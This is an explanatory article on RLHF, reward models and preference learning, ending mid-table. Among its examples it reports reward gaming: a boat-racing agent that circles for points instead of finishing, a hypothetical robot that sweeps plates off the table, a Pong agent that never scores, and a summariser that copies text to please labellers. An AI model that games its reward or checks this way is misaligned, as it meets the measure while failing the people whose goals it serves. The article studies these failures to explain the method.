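# Learning from human preferences: reward models, RLHF and direct preference optimisation

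## Why learn a reward instead of writing one

Learning from human preferences trains a machine on people's judgements of its behaviour. A person compares two things the machine did, or two answers it gave, and picks the better one. After thousands of such choices, training adjusts the machine to produce more of what people pick. Researchers developed the idea in robotics and video games. Developers now apply it mainly to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, whose release in late 2022 made the method widely known. Its classic form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A newer form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses the same kind of data with a simpler training procedure.

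Both methods exist because many goals are easy to recognise but hard to write down as a formula. Starting with a task where the formula is trivial to write makes it easier to see why one is needed.

### A thermostat that learns

Reinforcement learning trains a system, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its situation (the state), takes an action and receives a number (the reward) that measures how well things are going. Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses the example of a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature, and the two actions are turning the heater on and turning it off. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise.

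The thermostat chooses actions using a policy, which gives each possible action a probability in each state. An untrained thermostat might switch the heater on half the time whatever the temperature, and the room would swing between hot and cold. A sensible policy switches it on with probability 1 below 70°F and 0 otherwise. A trajectory is the record of states and actions in a run, such as 65°F, heater on, 67°F, heater on.

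Training looks for the policy whose trajectories collect the most reward on average. Writing $s_t$ and $a_t$ for the state and action at step $t$, the quantity to maximise is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\tau$ a trajectory it produces, $T$ the number of steps, and $\gamma$ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Somebody has to supply the reward function $r$, and the algorithm will optimise whatever they supply. The thermostat's reward function can be written in one line.

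### When the formula is wrong

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known case of a reward that went wrong, in which an agent learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people would take the aim to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. However, players earn points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would track the race well enough, and trained the agent on it.

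The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to when they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

The learning algorithm had not malfunctioned. DeepMind (2020) later classed the points for targets as a shaping reward, which is a reward given along the way to make a distant goal easier to learn. Such rewards can change which policy is best, and under the CoastRunners score the best policy was to go in circles. A stronger algorithm would presumably have circled more efficiently. The researchers had borrowed the score rather than inventing a careless formula of their own, and it works reasonably well for human players, who already want to win the race.

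A designer can patch the score in a video game, for instance by adding a large bonus for crossing the finish line. Rewards for other tasks are harder to patch. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) give the examples of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is unclear what that function should be. If the designer rewards a camera image with no objects on the table, the robot can get the full reward by sweeping the plates onto the floor. If the designer adds a penalty for broken plates, the robot can stack them on a chair instead, and if that is penalised too, it can still leave the crumbs. A reward for scrambling an egg is even harder to write, because it is hard even to guess which sensor readings distinguish a well-scrambled egg from a rubbery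 one. Christiano and colleagues point out that a simple formula that roughly captures the designer's intention will often produce behaviour that satisfies the formula but isn't what the designer wanted.

Yet almost anyone can look at the table and tell whether it is clean. If people can judge the result reliably, a machine might learn the reward from their judgements. The learned reward will still be an approximation and will have its own failures, but nobody has to foresee every loophole.

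### Showing, scoring and comparing

People can convey a goal without a formula by demonstrating the task, rating the agent's behaviour numerically, or comparing two pieces of behaviour. These methods require quite different things from the person.

A demonstrator has to perform the task well. The simplest way to use demonstrations is behavioural cloning, in which the machine learns to copy the demonstrator's action in each situation. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes a small drone that learned to fly down a forest trail this way. It was trained on images from cameras that a hiker wore, labelled with the hiker's walking directions. Errors compound in behavioural cloning because a small mistake puts the machine in a situation that the demonstrator never met, where it makes a larger one.

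Inverse reinforcement learning instead uses the demonstrations to infer a reward function under which the demonstrated actions are best, then trains a policy on that reward. The resulting policies are often more robust than cloned ones, but most versions of the method must solve a complete reinforcement-learning problem each time they update the reward estimate.

Demonstrations would probably have been enough for the boat, since nearly every human player tries to finish the course. They are of little use for a simulated robot with many joints and a nonhuman body, because nobody can steer it by hand.

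To rate an agent, a person only has to watch it and judge its behaviour with a number, perhaps minus one, zero or plus one, or a mark out of five. Zhang and colleagues compare the rater to a sports coach, who usually cannot match the athlete but still gives useful feedback. The difficulty is instead in using the scale consistently, since a four in the morning has to mean the same as a four in the afternoon, and the same as another rater's four. People also seem to rate an agent relative to its current behaviour, so an action that earns praise early in training earns less once the agent performs it routinely. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, an earlier survey by the same group (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019), cites simulations in which convergence depended on whether the algorithm interpreted the ratings as the trainer intended.

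A person comparing two pieces of behaviour only has to pick one, which takes neither skill at the task nor a stable idea of what a score of four means. Christiano and colleagues preferred comparisons because they found that people gave them far more consistently than absolute scores, though they report this as experience from running the study, not as a measured result. They also ran experiments with a program standing in for the human. On simulated robots, learning from comparisons worked much better than learning from scores, while on Atari games neither had a consistent advantage. For text, the case rests on the intuition, central to Lambert's account of preference data, that it is much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good answer.

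The drawback of comparisons is that each one carries very little information. We can't tell from a choice of A over B whether A is slightly or vastly better, or whether either is any good. Lambert notes that the chosen response is often not a correct answer, only a better one than the alternative shown. Some teams ask raters how strongly they prefer a response, on a scale of five or eight steps, but commonly reduce the result to a plain choice before training. So the method needs many comparisons and a way to turn them into something like a score.

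Researchers had tried these ideas on small problems well before 2017. In *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), a person sent reward signals to an agent while it played Tetris. The agent learned to predict the signals and chose the move it predicted the person would like most. By its third game it cleared more than 50 lines on average. Zhang and colleagues report that a 2018 version with a deep neural network ended up better at its task than the people who had trained it, which supports the point about the coach. *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* (Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, 2012) used comparisons instead of reward signals. Its agent shows an expert short runs of two policies from the same starting state and asks which is better, although a simulated expert gave the answers in the experiments. *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) was motivated by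 swarms of robots, where the desired behaviour belongs to the whole swarm. An expert can neither state a reward for a single robot nor demonstrate what it should do, but can still rank behaviours. The agent demonstrates a behaviour, the expert ranks it against the best one so far, and the agent updates its estimate of the expert's preferences and selects the next behaviour to show. A couple of dozen rankings were enough on two small test problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and dosing a simulated cancer treatment. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues scaled up the approach by using short clips instead of whole trajectories and deep networks instead of hand-coded features.

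### A language model is a policy too

A language model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the text so far. Multiplying these probabilities along a response $y$ gives the probability of the whole response to a prompt $x$:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{i}\pi(y_i\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

This is a policy in the same sense as in the thermostat example. The prompt corresponds to the room temperature, and the response to switching the heater. The standard setup is simpler in one respect, because the response does not determine the next prompt. A trajectory is therefore just one prompt and one response, with a single reward for the whole response and no need for the discount factor $\gamma$.

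The reward itself is harder to specify. Lambert contrasts asking which of two short poems about a goldfish is better with asking who is president of the United States. The factual question has a right answer, but no formula determines which poem is better. Hand-written rewards have made a strong return for tasks whose results can be checked. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, developers reward a model when its answer to a mathematics problem is correct or its code passes the tests. Tone, tact and the clarity of an explanation cannot be checked this way, so the signal for them still comes from comparisons by people, or by other models that stand in for them.

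### Two tools: KL divergence and the logistic function

The thermostat starts from nothing, but a language model arrives with a great deal of ability from its earlier training, and an algorithm that chases a reward can drag it far from that starting point. Trainers therefore keep a frozen copy, the reference model, and charge the policy for moving away from it. The usual measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence. For a given prompt it is

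$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Suppose only two responses are possible, A and B, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. Training moves the policy to 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. With natural logarithms the divergence is

$$0.9\,\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\,\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx 0.529-0.161=0.368$$

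A policy identical to the reference model has a divergence of zero, and a modest shift to 0.6 and 0.4 gives only about 0.02. The divergence grows disproportionately with larger shifts. It is also asymmetric, so swapping the two distributions in the earlier example gives a different value, 0.511.

Training then maximises the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence, where the developer chooses $\beta$. If A has a reward of 1 and B has a reward of 0, the move from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the expected reward by 0.4. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the penalty is about 0.04, so the move increases the total. With $\beta$ at 2, the penalty is about 0.74, which is more than the gain, so the move reduces the total.

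The other tool connects scores to choices. The logistic function squeezes any number $z$ into the range between 0 and 1:

$$\sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If $z$ is the score of response A minus the score of response B, the sigmoid $\sigma(z)$ models the probability that a person prefers A. When the scores are equal, $\sigma(0) = 0.5$, so a person is equally likely to prefer either response. When A leads by 2, $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$, so people pick A about 88 times in 100. The other 12 choices allow for raters who make mistakes or hesitate. Chess ratings use the same idea to convert a difference in points into a chance of winning.

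### From comparisons to a trained model

Developers can use these comparisons to train a language model in two ways. In RLHF, they first fit a separate network, the reward model, whose scores predict which response people chose. They then use reinforcement learning to make the language model produce higher-scoring responses, with a KL penalty to limit how far it moves from the reference model. In DPO, they train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. This training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with the reference model as the baseline.

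## How comparisons become a reward model

Turning raters' choices into a reward model's scores requires an assumption about how people choose. The usual assumption comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on ranking items from paired comparisons.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$. The probability that a rater picks response A over response B is then

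$$P(A\succ B\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)}+e^{r(x,B)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big)$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r(x,A)}$ turns it into the logistic function of the score gap. The predicted probability that a rater picks A is 73% for a gap of 1, 88% for a gap of 2 (as calculated above), and more than 99% for a gap of 5.

The formula can also be used to estimate the score gap from raters' choices. If 73 raters out of 100 pick A, the best-fitting gap is the logarithm of the odds, $\ln(73/27)$, which is about 1. If all 100 pick A, no finite gap fits best, because widening it always improves the fit a little. Trainers therefore need some way to keep the scores from growing without limit.

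Few datasets have a hundred votes on the same pair. Often a pair has a single label, and the reward model has to find features that chosen responses have in common. Training looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(r)=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_i^{+})-r(x_i,y_i^{-})\big)$$

where $y_i^{+}$ is the chosen response in comparison $i$ and $y_i^{-}$ the rejected one. If the model puts the chosen response ahead by 1, that comparison adds 0.31 to the sum. If it puts the chosen response behind by 1, it adds 1.31. The force with which a comparison pushes the two scores apart is $1-\sigma(\text{gap})$, or 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so the comparisons that the model gets wrong have the most influence on training.

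For text, developers usually build the network that produces the score from a language model. They replace the layer that outputs next-token probabilities with one that outputs a single number, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians. The rest of the network condenses the prompt and response into a long vector (4,096 numbers in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model), and the new layer computes a weighted sum of those numbers. In practice developers train the whole network. If they kept the vectors fixed, fitting the weights would be ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' vectors.

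In the running example, a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change and the user should check recent sources. The rater chose the second answer. The record does not show whether the rater liked it for being correct, longer or careful, and only other comparisons can separate these explanations.

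### Only differences count

If two responses have scores of 3 and 2, the predicted preference is 73%. If the scores are 103 and 102, it is still 73%, and the loss is the same. In general, replacing $r(x,y)$ with $r(x,y)+c(x)$ changes nothing, because the constant cancels in the subtraction:

$$\big[r(x,A)+c(x)\big]-\big[r(x,B)+c(x)\big]=r(x,A)-r(x,B)$$

The constant can differ from one prompt to the next, since raters only compare responses to the same prompt. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026) state in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* that the data identify the reward only up to a term that depends on the prompt. A sonnet with a score of 4 is therefore not necessarily better than a piece of tax advice with a score of 2.

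Doubling all the scores widens a gap of 1 to 2, which raises the predicted chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring response from 73% to 88%. The scale of the scores therefore reflects how consistently raters choose.

This approach depends on strong assumptions about people. One is that a single hidden score explains every choice. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, then A must lead C by 2 and win 88% of the time. If raters pick A over C only 60% of the time, no set of scores fits all three pairs. No scores can represent a rater who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, either. The same score also has to represent everyone, although people may want different things.

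The loss also treats labels as independent. Someone who ranks four responses produces six comparisons from a single reading, and misreading one response affects three of them.

Finally, the model assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the score gap. This implies that picking the better of two long proofs is as easy as picking the better of two short jokes if the gap is the same. It also implies that raters almost never make errors when the gap is large. At a gap of 10, a rater should pick the worse response about once in 22,000 comparisons, but people press the wrong key more often than that.

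### Christiano and colleagues' experiment

Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model in 2017 to train agents in simulated robotics and Atari games, with clips of behaviour in place of written responses. Their reward model predicts a reward for each moment, and the score of a clip is the sum over its length. Three processes run at the same time, each passing its output to the next:

1. The agent acts in its environment, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts its policy to collect more of the predicted reward.
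2. The system cuts pairs of clips from the agent's recent behaviour and shows them to a person, who picks the better one, calls a tie or says they can't tell.
3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons so far, and the agent starts using the updated version.

The Atari version instead trained only on the latest 3,000 labels, so that new ones would carry enough weight. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the system discards pairs the person could not judge.

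The clips lasted between one and two seconds. The reward model learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what was going on, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which the time people spent on a clip started to grow in proportion to its length.

The system used an ensemble of three reward models, each trained on a different random sample of the comparisons. The agent's reward was the average of their normalised outputs. To choose which pairs to show the person, the system drew ten times as many candidates as it needed, had each model predict the person's choice, and selected the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

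To account for mistaken key presses and lapses of attention, the researchers assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random. The predicted preference becomes $0.9\,\sigma(z)+0.05$, where $z$ is the score gap, so it stays between 5% and 95%. Without this assumption, a wrong label on a pair with a gap of 5 adds about 5.0 to the loss. With it, the same label adds 2.9 and no label can add more than 3.0, so a single mistake distorts the scores less.

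Most of the raters were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. They got a short description of each task and were told to pick the clip "in which better things happen". For the one-legged Hopper robot, "better" meant moving to the right, with height as the tie-breaker. Raters had to play an Atari game for five minutes before judging it. The researchers blacked out the score and hid the signals that an episode had ended, since an agent could have learned the goal from those alone.

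### Results on robots and games

The researchers compared the agents with others trained on the true reward, and with agents trained on the choices of a program that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 labels were enough to come close to the results of training on the true reward, although training was less stable. Depending on the task, labels from people ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient. People's labels worked better than the program's on a four-legged robot called Ant, apparently because the researchers had told raters to prefer clips in which it stood upright, which was a useful intermediate goal.

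The seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 labels from people. On most of them, agents trained on human labels did about as well as those trained on the same number of labels from the program, or slightly worse. Their results often matched those from 40% fewer program labels. In the racing game Enduro, however, the agent trained on human labels beat a standard algorithm that had the true reward. Random exploration seldom leads to overtaking another car, but raters gave credit for getting closer to one.

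The clear failure was Qbert, where the agent never learned to beat the first level from human labels. With the program's labels, it eventually came close to matching ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers suspect that short clips of Qbert are confusing to watch. If so, the method could learn the game, but the raters couldn't see in two seconds what a program could calculate. Each result with human labels comes from a single run, so small differences between games don't mean much.

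The researchers also taught behaviours for which no reward function existed, and this time they did the labelling themselves. Hopper learned to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. A two-legged robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and the Enduro agent learned to drive level with other cars from about 1,300.

For an Atari game, a day of computing cost about $25, and 5,000 labels took roughly five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage. People judged under 1% of the agent's interactions, but their labour already cost about as much as the computing, so the researchers concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns.

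They then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered, using the program's labels. Judging single frames instead of clips made the robots learn much less from each comparison. In another test, they collected all the labels at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to score, so the ball went back and forth in the same pattern indefinitely.

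Raters gave the early labels while the agent was still playing at random. A reward model trained on those labels captured only part of the goal, presumably because there was little skilled play to compare. As the agent improved, it reached situations that no rater had judged, and there were no new labels to correct the reward model. Christiano and colleagues concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

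### Choosing which pairs to label

Choosing pairs by ensemble disagreement had mixed results. On some tasks it did worse than choosing them at random, and the researchers called it a crude approximation. The idea is still sensible, because some comparisons are much more informative than others. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label's information about the gap $z$ is $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, which is 0.25 when the gap is zero, 0.10 when it is 2 and below 0.01 when it is 5. Paying for a comparison between a good answer and gibberish therefore yields very little information.

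A pair of clips isn't always worth labelling just because the predicted preference is close. If two clips are nearly identical, every reward model in the ensemble will give each clip about a 50% chance of being preferred, and one more label will not change much. Choosing pairs on which the reward models disagree is meant to find cases where they are uncertain because they lack data.

The problem matters more for language models, because people take longer to read answers than to watch two-second clips and a computer can easily generate more answers. Eight responses to a prompt give 28 possible pairs. Han and colleagues propose generating many responses, then labelling only the most useful pairs. Their method selects the pairs before any labels exist, because companies often send comparisons to raters in large batches. It favours pairs that reduce uncertainty about the parameters that matter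 most for the final policy, rather than trying to make every score equally precise. They tested it with DPO on film reviews and on a public dataset of conversations with an assistant, and it consistently needed fewer labels than the usual rules of thumb. Their mathematical guarantees assume that raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model.

### Testing a reward model for language

The simplest way to test a reward model is to set aside some comparisons during training, then count how often the model gives the chosen response the higher score. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The model can't reach 100% when raters disagree, and some of its apparent errors are bad labels. High agreement is evidence only about responses like those in the dataset, as the Pong agent illustrates.

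Public benchmarks use a fixed set of harder cases. *RewardBench* (2024) was the first to be widely used. Each item has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, and the items cover chat, reasoning and safety. Scores rose quickly, but leading models scored 20 or more points lower on its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025). *RewardBench 2* has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. In most domains, the reward model has to score one good response above three bad ones, so random guessing gets 25%.

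| Domain | Prompts | What should score highest | Best overall model, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | An answer without factual errors | 84.6 |
| Precise instructions | 160 | An answer that obeys an exact rule, such as avoiding the letter u | 66.3 |
| Mathematics | 183 | A correct solution | 77.6 |
| Safety | 450 | The right decision to help or refuse | 96.7 |
| Focus | 495 | An answer that stays on the question | 98.4 |
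| Ties | 102 | Every correct answer, with little difference between them | 81.2 |

The ties domain uses questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score red and green well above any wrong answer and close to each other. The model in the table, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1. This small specialised model beat much larger general-purpose models prompted to judge the answers.

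### Does a good score mean a good policy?

A reward model's benchmark score seems to predict fairly well how useful the model is for picking the best of several responses, but it is a poor guide to which of several decent reward models will train the best policy.

Malik and colleagues tested both uses. For best-of-n sampling, they had a language model write 16 responses to each prompt and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Across 113 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and performance on seven sets of tasks was 0.87, where 1 would be perfect. They then used 17 reward models to train the same language model with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The reward models with the lowest benchmark scores gave poor results, but those scoring anywhere from about 50 to 68 all brought the language model to roughly the same level, as long as they suited it.

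Some of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse than that. They had started from a different base model than the policy or had been trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to train their own model with a top reward model's recipe instead of downloading the top model. These mismatches probably matter less in best-of-n, because the language model doesn't change. In reinforcement learning the policy keeps changing, so the reward model has to score text that looks less and less like its training data.

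Even the best-of-n result may not hold everywhere. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow an individual's tastes, reports that its scores have a rank correlation of only 0.26 with best-of-n results and 0.37 with PPO results. The two older datasets it used for comparison had even lower correlations.

Other work on reinforcement learning mostly agrees that a reward model's benchmark score is a poor guide to the quality of the policy trained with it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the quality of the trained policy. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that RewardBench scores tracked reward-model quality overall, but that a higher score did not reliably lead to a better chat model. Using a larger reward model helped more in those experiments. One with 7 billion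 parameters tended to push the policy towards longer answers, while one with 72 billion kept the length stable.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compare two generative reward models, which write out a judgement before naming the better response. The two had almost identical scores on three benchmarks, including 87.9 and 88.5 on RewardBench 2. When each was used to train the same starting policy, the reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy improved on outside tests and the other collapsed.

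The written judgements may help explain the collapse. On one benchmark, the reward model behind it gave a bad reason for 59% of its correct verdicts, such as praising bullet points when the real difference was empathy, compared with 40% for the other model. A score that required a sound reason as well as a correct verdict correlated at 0.92 to 0.96 with the quality of the trained policy, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for accuracy alone. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, some of which Lai and colleagues had trained to give sound reasons. The models' accuracy also varied by only a few points, which makes a strong correlation with accuracy hard to find.

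In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison, training four language models with 13 reward models each. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the language model's improvement was still weak, staying below 0.4 and sometimes turning negative. Their explanation is that accuracy counts every error equally, although some errors are harmless and others help.

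An error in a reward model can help training. Suppose a policy gives an excellent response with probability 0.01, a mediocre one with probability 0.29 and bad ones with probability 0.70, and their true rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1. The average reward is about −0.46. In Shang and colleagues' simplified setting, a response's probability grows at a rate equal to that probability times the difference between the response's reward and the average. The rate is 0.015 for the excellent response and 0.365 for the mediocre one, which grows 25 times as fast only because the policy already produces it more often. The policy can then keep favouring the mediocre response for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre response −1 prevents this, although the error would lower the model's benchmark score.

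The same reward model can therefore be good for one policy and bad for another. Shang and colleagues adjusted the accuracy measure to ignore errors where the rejected responses score below the policy's current average. This usually improved the prediction, but the correlations were still low.

Even a large, accurate reward model can give the policy little to learn from. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an accurate judge with 8 billion parameters gave nearly the same reward to all four responses in each group examined. The training algorithm learns from differences within a group, so it had almost no signal. A smaller judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, gave more varied rewards and trained the best policy, at least according to GPT-4o's scores on 100 test prompts.

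Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found a similar reversal in creative writing. They trained a large judge on votes for stories on Reddit. It agreed with 79% of held-out votes, and they treated its verdicts as the truth when training and testing smaller judges. Judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate than judges that answered at once, but policies trained with the less accurate kind reached a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning may not be the cause. In a separate test, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy.

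It is also unclear whether readers would agree that those stories were better. In one setting, 94% of the outputs from the quick judge's best policy began with the same line. When Raychev and colleagues had a different language model compare 80 pairs of stories, it picked the one from the quick judges' policies in 42 pairs, about what chance would produce.

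## How RLHF trains a language model to follow instructions

Two years after the Atari experiments, a group at OpenAI that included Christiano applied the same method to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). They trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to continue passages from books in a chosen style. Labellers saw four continuations at a time and picked the best. After the model was trained on 5,000 of these choices, labellers preferred its text to the original model's in 88% of cases when the goal was a positive tone, and in 86% when it was vivid description. For summaries, the researchers used up to 60,000 labels, but the model mostly copied, lifting whole sentences 71% of the time from Reddit posts and 98% of the time from news articles. Labellers preferred its Reddit summaries to the human-written ones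 in 96% of cases, yet in 55% of cases they preferred a copy of the post's first three sentences to the model's summary. The researchers had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy, which is quick to check in a copied sentence, but had not mentioned copying.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, returned to the Reddit posts with larger models and much closer supervision of the labellers. They collected comparisons in large batches and started from a model that had already learned to imitate people's summaries. Labellers chose the output of their 1.3-billion-parameter model over the poster's own summary 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that only imitated human summaries. Part of the gain came from length, since the trained models wrote longer summaries. Controlling for length lowered the win rate of their 6.7-billion-parameter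 model by about five percentage points, to roughly 65%.

### From summaries to instructions

Summarising is a single task for which Reddit users had already written millions of examples, whereas a general assistant has to handle whatever people type. GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020, had learned only to continue text from the internet. When researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, it produced three more writing assignments. This was a reasonable continuation, since web pages often list one exercise after another, but it didn't provide the story they had asked for.

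In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained versions of GPT-3 with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters to treat such text as a request. They called these models InstructGPT, and the largest one did write the story about the frog. Lambert presents their procedure as the canonical RLHF recipe. Its three steps are supervised fine-tuning (SFT), training a reward model, and reinforcement learning with PPO.

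| Step | Training prompts | From labellers | From customers | What people supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | An example response |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
| PPO | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing beyond the prompt |

The customers typed their prompts into a web page where OpenAI let them try early versions of the model. Almost half of the prompts asked for a piece of writing, 12% were open questions and 11% asked for ideas. The researchers took at most 200 prompts from each customer and put no customer's prompts in both the training set and the test set.

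### Learning from demonstrations

In the first step, about 40 contractors wrote the responses they thought the model should give. They also had to write most of the prompts, because customers rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions at the time. The model then trained on these demonstrations by predicting each next token, as in pretraining.

The researchers trained the model on the demonstrations 16 times. After the first pass, it got worse at predicting demonstrations it had not seen, which is normally a sign to stop training. But its reward-model scores and its ratings from people kept improving, so a model can evidently get better at writing responses that labellers like while getting worse at predicting their exact words. The researchers therefore used the reward model to choose the final version.

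Stiennon and colleagues had given a reason for this. Imitation training doesn't distinguish between important errors and trivial ones, so it may penalise an invented fact no more than a different choice of synonym. It also trains the model to copy every demonstration, including the poor ones. Lambert points out that preference training adds negative examples, which imitation training lacks, and judges the whole response instead of one token at a time.

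Ouyang and colleagues trained a separate SFT model for the later reinforcement learning, making two passes through the demonstrations and mixing in some pretraining text. They used this model as both the starting point for the policy and the frozen reference model.

### Ranking four to nine responses

In the second step, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Ranking saves reading time because a ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four responses give 6 pairs and nine give 36. The 33,207 prompts therefore gave about 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, before the researchers dropped the ties.

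The pairs from one ranking overlap heavily. With nine responses, each response appears in eight of the 36 pairs. At first the researchers shuffled the pairs from all the prompts together. The reward model could then meet the same response in eight separate updates during a single pass through the data, and it overfitted, so it did worse on rankings it had not seen. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from a ranking in one batch, where they contribute to a single update. The loss for a prompt is the Bradley–Terry loss averaged over its pairs:

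$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{\text{pairs}}\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^{+})-r(x,y^{-})\big)$$

Dividing each ranking's loss by its number of pairs stops a ranking of nine responses from counting six times as much as a ranking of four. Processing all the pairs from a ranking together also takes less compute, because the network scores each of the nine responses once and reuses those scores in all 36 comparisons.

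The researchers trained all three sizes of policy against the same 6-billion-parameter reward model. A 175-billion-parameter version could fit the comparisons slightly better, but its training was less stable and the third step would have needed much more compute. To test whether the scores reflected only the habits of particular labellers, the researchers split the labellers into five groups and trained on four at a time. The reward model predicted the choices of the excluded group 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups it had learned from. Labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so there was little room to do better.

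Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, so the researchers shifted them to make the labellers' own demonstrations average 0. A positive score then means roughly that the reward model rates a response above a typical human-written one.

### The objective

The third step needs prompts but no new labels. It maximises the KL-regularised objective, the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence, averaged over all the prompts:

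$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $D$ is the collection of customers' prompts. The KL divergence is an average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. Trainers can therefore subtract the penalty from the reward of each sampled response. With this change, and with a third term that Ouyang and colleagues added, the full objective is

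$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi(z)\big]$$

The last term rewards the policy for still giving high probability to passages $z$ from GPT-3's original training text. Its weight $\gamma$ is unrelated to the discount factor from the thermostat example. The researchers set $\beta$ to 0.02 and $\gamma$ to 27.8.

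The question about the president of South Africa can also illustrate how the penalty affects one response. Suppose the policy answers "It is Cyril Ramaphosa", each word is one token, and the reward model gives the answer a score of 1.5. The reward model scores only the complete response, but training applies the penalty at each token.

| Token | Reference probability | Policy probability | Log ratio | Reward at this token |
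|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.10 | −0.022 |
| is | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.29 | +0.006 |
| Cyril | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.69 | −0.014 |
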